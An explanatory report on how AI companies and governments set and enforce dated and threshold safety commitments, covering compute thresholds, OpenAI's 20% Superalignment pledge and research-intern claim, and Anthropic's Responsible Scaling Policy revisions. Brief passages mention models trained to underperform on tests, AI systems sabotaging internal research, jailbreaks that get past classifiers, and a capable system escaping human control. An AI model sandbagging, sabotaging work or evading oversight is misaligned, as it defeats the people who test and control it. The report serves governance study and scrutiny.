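# Dated commitments on AI compute, capability and safety: how they are set, kept and enforced

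## What a dated commitment is and what it needs to work

A dated commitment is a public promise or legal duty to do something, or to refrain from it, by a stated calendar date. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and the governments that regulate those companies have made many such commitments. Developers have promised to use a share of their computing power for safety research, or to publish a policy by a certain month. Lawmakers have set dates by which developers must register, report or submit to an audit. Sixteen companies, for example, announced that they would have safety frameworks by the time of a summit in France in early 2025 (Karnofsky 2024). A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. When the summit opened, anyone could check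 whether the documents existed.

A threshold commitment takes effect when some measured quantity reaches a set level, whatever the date. For example, the European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission once the training of a model takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Dates and thresholds are often combined, and a law may start to apply on a given day but cover only models above a threshold. Company policies tend to require that a particular safeguard exist before anyone deploys a model with a particular capability. This is also a deadline, but it has no fixed date because it depends on the developer's own progress.

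A date is easy to check, but the technology may have changed a lot by the time the date arrives. A threshold tracks those changes better, but someone has to measure whether it has been reached, and this is often the company with the most to lose from a high reading.

### If-then commitments

Karnofsky calls the capability version an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or further development until they are. Without the delay, the promise is only an intention to build safeguards at some point. Karnofsky worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and by mid-2024 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published a policy of this kind.

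In Karnofsky's worked example, the "tripwire", meaning the capability that sets off the duty, is the ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. As a rough guide, the person has a college education but no deep expertise, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and a chance of success above 10%. A developer whose model has this ability may deploy it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. The developer may keep the model, even without deploying it, only if terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain its weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, because anyone who holds the weights can undo the model's safety training.

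Testing whether a model has reached a tripwire is much harder than writing the tripwire down. The ideal experiment would give novices the model and a laboratory and see whether they produced a weapon, but nobody can run it. Testers can instead give people harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, though this takes considerable time and money. As of 2024, they mostly asked the model questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on these would probably make a poor adviser, but doing well doesn't establish that it would make a good one. Developers can allow for this with a buffer, so that the duty starts when tests show the capability is near. Even then, a negative result isn't conclusive, because the model may do better later with other prompts, extra tools or more training.

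Much of the appeal is political. Someone who expects dangerous capabilities next year and someone who doubts they will ever come can sign the same text, since the sceptic expects it to require little beyond testing. But Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and he warned that AI could progress too fast for the framework to mature in time.

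### The parts of a commitment

It helps to take any commitment apart into the same seven pieces. Published texts often leave one or more of them blank.

- Whom it binds: one company, a government body, or every frontier developer, meaning a company that trains models at or near the most capable level of the day (some laws define the group by computing power and revenue).
- What somebody has to measure. This can be a number of operations, a test result, a share of a budget, or merely whether a document exists.
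- The date or trigger, with any grace period. A grace period is the time between a rule's taking effect and the date from which authorities enforce it or extend it to existing models.
- Who judges whether the trigger has come and whether the promiser has done enough.
- What follows a miss.
- Who may change the terms, and when. An escape clause lets the promiser relax the commitment in stated circumstances.
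- What it assumes about others. A conditional commitment binds only if named others do the same, or lapses if they do not.

Karnofsky's weapons example is precise about the trigger and fairly precise about the safeguards. It has no outside judge and no penalty, and he treats adding them as work still to do.

### Training compute as the measure

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It does not measure speed. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, and 10^25 FLOP is a one followed by 25 zeros. An Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI training, performs about 1.9 x 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). At that speed, 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 A100s one week, and 10^26 would take about 530,000. Real training runs need more chips or more time, because chips do not sustain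 their rated speed.

Regulators like training compute as a measure for practical reasons. A developer can calculate it before training begins from the planned size of the model and the amount of data. Developers have to do this anyway to budget for the run. The number is comparable across different hardware. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so an outsider could check a developer's figure without seeing the model's design or its data. Compute also costs money, which keeps small actors out of scope. Heim and Koessler put the chip rental for a run of 10^26 FLOP at roughly $70 million and for 10^25 at $7 million, assuming an optimistic rental price. More compute also tends to mean a more capable model. Researchers have found "scaling laws", which describe how a model's prediction errors shrink in a regular way as training compute grows.

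Compute is linked to risk through a chain of loose correlations, from compute to prediction errors, from errors to capabilities, and from capabilities to risk. Capabilities sometimes jump while errors fall smoothly. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. Some dangerous models are also small. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article broadly in favour of thresholds, cites MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that researchers repurposed to search for toxic molecules. It found tens of thousands in under six hours.

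A compute threshold also has to specify which computation counts. After the main training run ("pre-training"), developers refine a model further, and this post-training can raise its capabilities as much as a 5x to 20x increase in training compute would. The EU counts the operations spent on this refinement. Heim and Koessler would leave them out, partly because fine-tuning usually took around 1% of the pre-training total. That reason has weakened since 2024. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to a September 2025 analysis listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page. Developers can also spend compute when the model runs, letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times, and training thresholds don't include that compute. *Beyond Training (2026)* summarizes the computer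 scientist Sara Hooker's criticism that thresholds ignore what happens after training and assume a stable link between compute and capability that the evidence does not support.

Heim and Koessler answer that Hooker misjudges what a threshold is for. They want compute to serve as an initial filter that identifies which models deserve notification and testing, while the test results determine which safeguards a developer must adopt. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI (2024)* similarly concludes that compute should not feed directly into high-stakes decisions. Filtering by capability from the start has its own drawbacks. Testers have no standard method, they can test a model only after the developer has paid for it, and a developer might choose favourable tests or train a model to underperform on them. Compute therefore seems defensible as a filter. The harder objection is that a particular number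 does not keep its meaning once it is in a statute.

### A fixed number in a moving field

*Trends in AI*, a tracking page that the research institute Epoch AI updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020. Epoch AI elsewhere gives a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x. If the largest training run grows by a factor of g each year, it reaches a line set at k times today's largest run after log k / log g years. When k and g are both 5, that takes one year. At 4x growth it takes 14 months and at 6x it takes 11, so the uncertainty matters little here. Setting the line higher adds relatively little time. At 5x growth, the largest run reaches ten times today's level in about 17 months and a hundred times in under three years.

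Developers have already passed one such number, 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to exceed it, in February 2025, and extrapolating the trend gives around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) made a separate forecast based on total spending on compute. It projected 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, up from roughly 30 at the time of writing, and 45 to 148 above 10^26, up from two. If these forecasts are right, a regulator with enough staff for 30 models would be understaffed.

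These trends span several years, and training compute may have grown more slowly recently. Anson Ho wrote in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

Meanwhile, the compute needed for a given capability falls as developers find better algorithms and better data. If it falls 3x a year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP needs about 1.1 x 10^25 FLOP (10^26 / 3^2) two years later. The factor of three comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which studied 231 models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Ho reports a much wider interval for the same estimate on updated data, 1.5x to 64x a year. His own best guess across all the evidence is 10x a year, with an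 80% interval of 2x to 50x.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the rate comes from | Needed after two years, from 10^26 FLOP | Time to fall to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | low end of Ho's interval | 2.5 x 10^25 | 3 years 4 months |
| 3x | Epoch AI's 231-model study | 1.1 x 10^25 | 2 years 1 month |
| 10x | Ho's best guess | 10^24 | 1 year |
| 50x | high end of Ho's interval | 4 x 10^22 | 7 months |

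Other estimates do not narrow this much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives roughly 2x to 6x, from a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks (2025)* directly compares models that reached the same level with less compute. The yearly reductions ranged from 2x to 400x, with a median near 10x, and the researchers consider the method quite unreliable. MIRI estimates that catch-up progress might be 60× per year (*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*). In October 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) still found existing estimates an order of magnitude apart.

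The savings also may not reach everyone. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI (2025)* presents evidence that many efficiency gains appear only at large scale and so have favoured developers with a lot of compute. If so, a small company could not build a frontier model for a ninth of the price just by waiting two years. The evidence is thin, though. Ho points out that the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the researchers extrapolated from there to 10^23.

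Even at the cautious 3x, a fixed threshold has two problems. It covers more and more models, many of them ordinary by then, and capabilities that once needed a training run above the threshold become available below it. Changing the threshold in either direction eases one problem but worsens the other. Lawmakers can let a regulator update it, but that helps only if the regulator acts in time. Kumar and Manning also examined a relative threshold, which covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run to date, and found that it captured a steady median of 14 to 16 models a year. But at 5x growth, a model that sets the record today would no longer be covered in about 17 months, whether or not anyone had found it safe. A third option is to measure "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms much as economists adjust prices for inflation. There is no agreed way to calculate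 it, and the table above suggests why.

The same arithmetic applies to plain dates. If the trend holds, the largest training run will grow fivefold during a one-year grace period and twenty-five-fold during a two-year one.

### Means of enforcement

Fining a developer for missing a commitment requires a statute and an authority able to prove the breach, and a company that expects to earn more from the breach than the fine may just pay it. An authority can also forbid the sale of a model in its territory, which usually hurts more than a fine, though how much depends on the business the developer does there. Under a contract, a customer or an investor can make payment depend on a safeguard and can sue or leave if it is missing, but the general public has no such claim.

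Audits carry no penalty themselves, but they matter because every other sanction depends on someone discovering the breach. A company can lose customers and staff through bad publicity, but only if its promise was clear enough for outsiders to recognise a breach. Internal governance, such as a board's right to block a release, can act fastest, but it leaves the company to judge its own breach. In 2024, the voluntary policies that Karnofsky surveyed relied on boards, wider internal disclosure and plans for external audits. He thought formal standards and regulation might follow once these practices had matured, conceivably within about two years.

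A voluntary promise can acquire some legal force without a new statute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes two possible routes in American law. A court might hold that a public commitment to security testing created a duty of care towards people later harmed by a failure. A company that advertised its adherence to a safety policy but did not follow it might also face a claim for false or misleading advertising. Neither route would help before a company broke its commitment.

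### Rivals

Enforcing a commitment against one developer does not restrain the others. In a collective action problem, everyone would gain if all showed restraint, but anyone who does so alone loses. Several developers might all prefer to spend six more months on safeguards. If only one waits, it gives up customers, revenue and influence, and the dangerous model still arrives at about the same time. Each developer therefore has a reason to go ahead, even if none likes the result. Governments face the same problem, because a country with strict rules may lose developers to a more lenient one.

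Karnofsky acknowledged that partial enforcement could put responsible companies at a disadvantage, and suggested that early voluntary commitments include an escape clause letting a company stop adhering if a rival outside the commitment came close to building more capable models. Such a clause makes a commitment easier to sign, but it releases the company when the race is closest, which is when the safeguards would matter most. The company also decides how close the rival is, unless the commitment names another judge. A conditional commitment, in which each party holds back only while the others do, avoids some of these problems, but each party needs a way to see what the others are doing. Compute has an advantage over capability tests here because outsiders can in principle verify its use without learning a developer's secrets. Heim and Koessler suggest that this could support verifiable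 commitments between companies and even between states.

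## OpenAI's dated targets for safety compute and automated research

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a share of its computing power to safety research and gave itself four years to solve the problem behind that research. That deadline has not passed, but OpenAI dissolved the team at the centre of the work within a year of making the promise. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, set dates for automating research, with an "intern" due by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI says it met the September 2026 date.

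### The Superalignment pledge

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, set out the promise in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Alignment means getting AI systems to follow human intentions, and the methods used at the time depended on people's ability to supervise the models. Sutskever and Leike expected those methods to fail for superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, which they thought could arrive within the decade.

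The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. This would require a training method in which AI systems helped people check other AI systems, as well as automated searches for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside the model. As a final test, the team would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its techniques detected them.

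OpenAI said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work, and set a goal of solving the core technical challenges in that time. Sutskever and Leike called the goal incredibly ambitious and did not guarantee success, so strictly speaking only the compute was a promise. They said a solution had to include evidence and arguments that convinced other machine learning and safety researchers. They did not explain why they had chosen 20% or four years.

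### What "secured to date" left open

The pledge covers a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so compute it acquired later does not increase the amount it owes. But "secured" could mean chips already running or capacity under contract for later years, and OpenAI did not say how much it had of either. Nobody outside the company could therefore calculate the pledged amount.

OpenAI also left unclear how it would spread the compute over the four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune investigation, quotes a person familiar with the team who said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the compute in the fourth year.

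Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute a year by July 2023, and its total then doubled annually. Safety would get 20 units every year under the first reading, but only 20 units altogether under the others.

| Year from July 2023 | Total compute | 20 units every year | 5 units every year | 1 unit a year, then 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Second | 200 | 10% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
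| Third | 400 | 5% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Fourth | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| All four | 1,500 | 5.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Even on the most generous reading, OpenAI could keep its promise and spend about a twentieth of its compute on the problem. The doubling is an assumption, but OpenAI later agreed to buy very large amounts of computing power, none of which counts toward the 2023 base. A letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren lists commitments to buy $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft and $300 billion from Oracle, plus at least 10 gigawatts of computing power from Nvidia.

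A fixed amount of compute is a reasonable thing to promise. A company can budget for it without knowing how fast its business will grow, and a fifth of everything OpenAI had in 2023 would have been a lot for a new research team. Leike called it "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). But many readers thought the promise also covered compute OpenAI would acquire later. The South China Morning Post described it as a fifth of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which omits the 2023 cut-off.

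It was also unclear whose work counted toward the commitment. In the announcement, OpenAI called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" and said many teams would contribute. But it tied the compute to superintelligence alignment, and said the new team's work was in addition to existing work on the safety of current models like ChatGPT and on risks such as misuse and bias.

### What became of the team and its compute

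Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up their team of about 25 people. The company said it was "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts", according to Engadget's *The OpenAI team tasked with protecting humanity is no more*. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do, and he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then defended the company's willingness to delay releases over safety concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024).

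Four days after that report, Fortune published Kahn's account, in which about six people familiar with the team's work said it never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. The team got a much smaller allocation in the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI revised each quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between revisions, but according to these sources senior managers routinely refused. The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the compute shortage stopped its more ambitious projects.

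Most of the sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Altman as chief executive and Altman soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one person with enough standing to argue for its budget. Another source said the problem had existed from the start. All of them spoke anonymously, for fear of losing their jobs or their shares. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's requests for comment.

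The account is fairly convincing about how the team was treated, since several people agreed on the main point and Leike had made the same complaint under his own name. It doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its written promise, because the sources described one team's budget ten months into a four-year period, and the wording allowed OpenAI to count other teams' compute and to start late. Still, if OpenAI was refusing compute to its chief research bet on the problem, it is hard to see which other team was using the promised fifth.

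In July 2024 five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour the commitment and, if not, what percentage of its compute went to safety research. They described the promise as 20% of "its computing resources", without the 2023 cut-off. OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold its promise to put 20% towards safety-related research over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Altman then posted that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company", NDTV reported. Neither the reply nor the post included a figure for how much compute OpenAI had used for safety so far.

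OpenAI was now describing a broader purpose than in 2023, because "safety efforts" could include the work on current products that the original announcement had kept separate. If they do, OpenAI can meet the target partly with compute it would have used anyway. Altman's post also left out the words "secured to date". Read alone, the post promises a fifth of a growing total, which would be far more compute than the 2023 text required. The letter to the senators had kept the narrower base of compute already secured.

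A similar figure appeared in August 2026, when OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20% in compute overhead, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. This compute is used to watch models while they work and is separate from the compute OpenAI promised for research in 2023, although the company could perhaps count it under Altman's 2024 wording.

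### What July 2027 can settle

The four years end in July 2027, and OpenAI can still catch up on the compute before then. Doing so would probably take only a small share of what it has by that point. In the example above, the whole 20 units are 2.5% of the fourth year's total. But outsiders will not be able to check unless OpenAI publishes both the size of its 2023 stock and how much compute it has used for alignment since.

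OpenAI seems able to keep such records. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the chips the company allocated to one class of models for a type of training had fallen by 59.2% in a week, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. Dividing compute by research purpose is harder, because an experiment may serve both safety and capability, but a rough figure should be possible.

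OpenAI does not claim to have reached the scientific goal. In the same post it wrote that it did not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, and that it could not assume safety research would keep pace. By December 2026 Altman and Brockman were arguing that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). If they are right, solving the 2023 problem on time would not guarantee human control of such a system.

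OpenAI's target dates no longer fit together well. In 2023 it expected to solve alignment with the help of an automated researcher, but it now aims to have an automated AI researcher in March 2028, eight months after its deadline for solving alignment. The two systems need not be identical, since a narrower one might do useful alignment work sooner.

### The research intern and the automated researcher

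Altman first gave the two later dates in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the first target, an AI research intern. It defined this as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It defined an automated AI researcher as a system that can work under human supervision to advance both alignment and deep learning, the technique behind current AI models.

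The intern definition sets no minimum success rate, so a system that finishes three-day tasks only one time in ten could arguably meet it. OpenAI also didn't say how much direction a person may give before the work no longer counts as the system's own.

OpenAI's main evidence came from the coding agents its researchers use, which are AI systems that write and run code over many steps. An AI classifier judged whether each task that researchers had given the agents had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and grouped the rest by how long a person would have needed to do them. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. But over six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention.

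The second instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which came out on 18 November, gave estimates for work that agents completed on their own:

| Estimated human time for the task | Completed alone, March 2026 | Completed alone, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A month after the deadline, agents working alone still failed about two thirds of tasks that would fill most of a working day. This shows how modest the claim was, but does not contradict it, because OpenAI had defined the intern as working under human direction. The definition also mentions tasks of a few days, but OpenAI's headline figures stop at eight hours.

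Results depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs a finished model for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives figures for broader categories from August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

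The upward trend is also hard to interpret because, as OpenAI warned, some of the gain may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) highlighted this caveat. If researchers learn what agents do badly and stop asking for it, the success rate rises even if the model hasn't improved. The trend could also understate improvement, because OpenAI reported in September that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks. Grouping tasks by length only partly corrects for these changes in task selection.

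Usage figures are even weaker evidence of whether OpenAI reached its target. By mid-August, its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Researchers were also running more experiments each, but the company's available compute had grown too.

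Interviews with OpenAI staff give a better idea of how far the company is from its 2028 target. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the researchers responsible for the main training stage credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and one credited Codex with key insights. Researchers on later training stages and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. Some complained that agents lacked research judgment and produced sloppy work, though one had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

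This is progress towards an automated researcher, but it would be hard to base a forecast for March 2028 on it. OpenAI has not said how much of the research process the system must handle or how reliably. "Advancing deep learning under human supervision" might already describe some of those conversations with Codex. Unless OpenAI publishes a test beforehand, it will be as free to declare success in 2028 as it was in 2026.

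### Who did the measuring

OpenAI defined what counts as the intern, collected the data and announced the result. It deserves some credit for publishing methods and unflattering numbers, and it called the measurements preliminary. But the data come from private work sessions, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

OpenAI has since arranged for four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, to carry out reviews inside the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* from 16 November 2026. They will study whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI's monitoring and other safeguards work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They will not check the intern claim, though the access OpenAI describes, which can include source code, internal data and discussions with its researchers, would probably let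 an assessor do so by marking a sample of the agents' tasks.

Nobody has published a measurement of whether OpenAI kept its compute pledge. The evidence consists of anonymous accounts and Leike's complaints on one side and OpenAI's assurances on the other. The closest OpenAI has come to a measurement is its November report that documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September 2026. That increase in staff time may reflect a real change in priorities, but it doesn't show how much compute safety work received.

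Incentives probably explain some of the difference. OpenAI can use and sell a successful research agent, so it has commercial reasons to measure and announce one. Chips reserved for long-term safety work can't be used for products, and a published share would give critics a number to hold the company to. However, announcing research automation also invites regulation. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, notes that alongside the September claim, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

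### What the promises assumed about rivals

The 2023 pledge had no condition about competitors. OpenAI did not ask other developers to match the 20%, and it offered to help make their models safe too. It also did not reserve a right to cut the share if a rival pulled ahead, and it had little need to, because without a schedule or a published total it could delay the spending at any time without openly breaking its word.

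Competition pushes OpenAI towards meeting its research targets, which don't require anyone to hold back. The safety condition attached to them is harder to keep, since OpenAI says it will slow or stop development when it cannot sufficiently safeguard a system. InfoCom reports that after pausing some of its training in 2026, the company said the pause had hurt it competitively and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI now wants shared standards, so that more careful companies do not lose ground. It also wants the law to require all developers to report their progress towards recursive self-improvement, and says it will keep publishing its own figures without such a requirement.

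## Anthropic's move from safety thresholds to dated goals

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began with threshold commitments. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first safety framework from any AI company, and promised to hold back more capable models until it had safeguards to match. In February 2026 it withdrew that general promise, arguing that some of its commitments made sense only if other developers matched them, and began publishing a list of safety goals with target dates instead. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued for if-then commitments in 2024, led the rewrite of the RSP.

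### Safety levels and the promise to pause

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and attached a set of safeguards to each. Its models were then at ASL-2, and ASL-3 was the next level of risk. Anthropic defined only these two levels because it expected detailed rules for later ones to go out of date, and it promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3.

Anthropic committed in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if its models became more capable before the safeguards were ready. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company's statement supporting the British government's call for such policies, described this commitment as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. A year later, *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* restated a "core commitment" not to train or deploy models without measures that kept risks acceptable.

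By July 2026 Anthropic had issued nine versions of the policy, five of them in less than five months.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version, with ASLs and the promise to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | More flexible tests at longer intervals; wider escape clause |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New thresholds for weapons and AI research; no more promise to define the next level in advance |
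| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Fewer kinds of insider that ASL-3 security has to stop |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Company plans separate from industry recommendations; roadmap and Risk Reports; no implied pause |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | New wording for the automated research threshold; explicit freedom to pause in other cases |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Power for Anthropic's trustees to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
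| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New wording for the threshold on novel weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Automated research threshold revised again; fewer staff see fully unredacted Risk Reports |

The early policy also set a deadline by requiring Anthropic to repeat its capability tests every three months. Anthropic (2026), on its page of policy updates, lists several shortfalls from the first year. One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. In one domain, the company had not designed its tests to establish the required safety buffer, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale.

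Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models much less safe, and it doubled the interval to six months. It explained that the short interval had pushed teams to test often rather than well. That is plausible, and the three-day delay probably did no harm. Still, Anthropic responded to a missed deadline by giving itself more time, and it did not need anyone else's agreement to do so.

Anthropic dropped its promise about ASL-4 in March 2025, about two months before it first used the ASL-3 safeguards. The company argued that dangerous capabilities do not come in neat groups, and said it would now review its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

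### The escape clause

Anthropic's policy had a narrow escape clause from the start. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, traces how the clause widened. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI could help to stop it.

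Under version 2.0, Anthropic might lower its safeguards without an emergency if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds and lacked equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a comparison of the old and new texts, quotes this clause from a footnote to the rules on changing the policy.

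Any competitor with weaker safeguards could therefore release Anthropic from its requirements, and this could easily happen because no competitor had agreed to follow Anthropic's standards. From October 2024 the required safeguards were in principle conditional commitments, although a reader who skipped the footnotes would have thought they were unconditional.

### ASL-3 and the change of May 2025

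Anthropic began using its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had published a non-binding plan for them the previous October. The plan combined access rules for different groups of users with classifiers, AI systems that scan prompts and answers in real time and block dangerous ones. Slower monitoring would look for misuse the classifiers had missed, and a response team would fix newly discovered ways around the safeguards, known as "jailbreaks". To protect the model weights, Anthropic planned to require several people's approval for access and to plant fake weights as bait for intruders.

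In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) credits the RSP with making this happen and calls it a "forcing function", a public goal that gets many departments to work together on something they might otherwise put off. This is the company's own account, but it is the best evidence that the threshold design could produce costly safeguards. Anthropic built the protections that its own rules required before it could release the model.

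On 14 May 2025 Anthropic also widened an exclusion in its ASL-3 security standard. The standard had excluded one kind of attacker, the "highly sophisticated state-compromised insider", meaning an employee working for a capable government. The revision, which Anthropic called minor, extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

Anthropic gives its reasons in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The weapons risk behind ASL-3 involves large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. Anthropic considered this more likely to result from a jailbreak that works on any question than from theft of the model. Few employees could steal a model, so theft by employees added little to the risk. The relevant risks from automated AI research came mainly from AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, which does not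 require stolen weights.

The argument about numbers is incomplete, because an insider who published the weights would give everyone a model without safeguards. A single theft could therefore have the same result as the jailbreak. Anthropic may still be right that theft is less likely. But it narrowed the standard in the same month it had to meet it, and outsiders cannot tell whether its security would have passed under the earlier wording. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with the public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, although what counted as adequate had changed.

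### Version 3.0

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company separated what it planned to do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. It listed both for four levels of capability:

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep the ASL-3 safeguards or better ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
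| Helping expert-backed teams to make new types | Extend safeguards of ASL-3 strength to more uses; advise policymakers on detection | The same for well-resourced attackers, probably with RAND Security Level 4 |
| Sabotage by AI systems with extensive access to sensitive assets | Report on capabilities, behaviour and monitoring | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
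| Automating the work of large research teams | Complete the main roadmap projects; publish Risk Reports with outside review | Strong arguments covering state-backed attackers, malicious staff and the models themselves |

RAND Security Level 4 is a standard for protecting model weights against government-backed attackers. Under version 2, it was a future requirement for Anthropic, called the ASL-4 security standard. Anthropic also has a new duty to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the overall risk from its models and explaining whether their benefits justify it. It published one on 14 August 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), so the next is due by mid-February 2027.

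The main argument for the change is the collective action problem. Anthropic added that a developer pausing alone would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

This alone does not explain why the policy needed a rewrite, since the escape clause already covered rivals with weaker safeguards. The bigger difference is the starting point. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from a high level of safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. Now it starts from a lower level and will raise it if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. The stronger safeguards therefore no longer apply by default when nobody knows what competitors are doing, as they did under the old rule.

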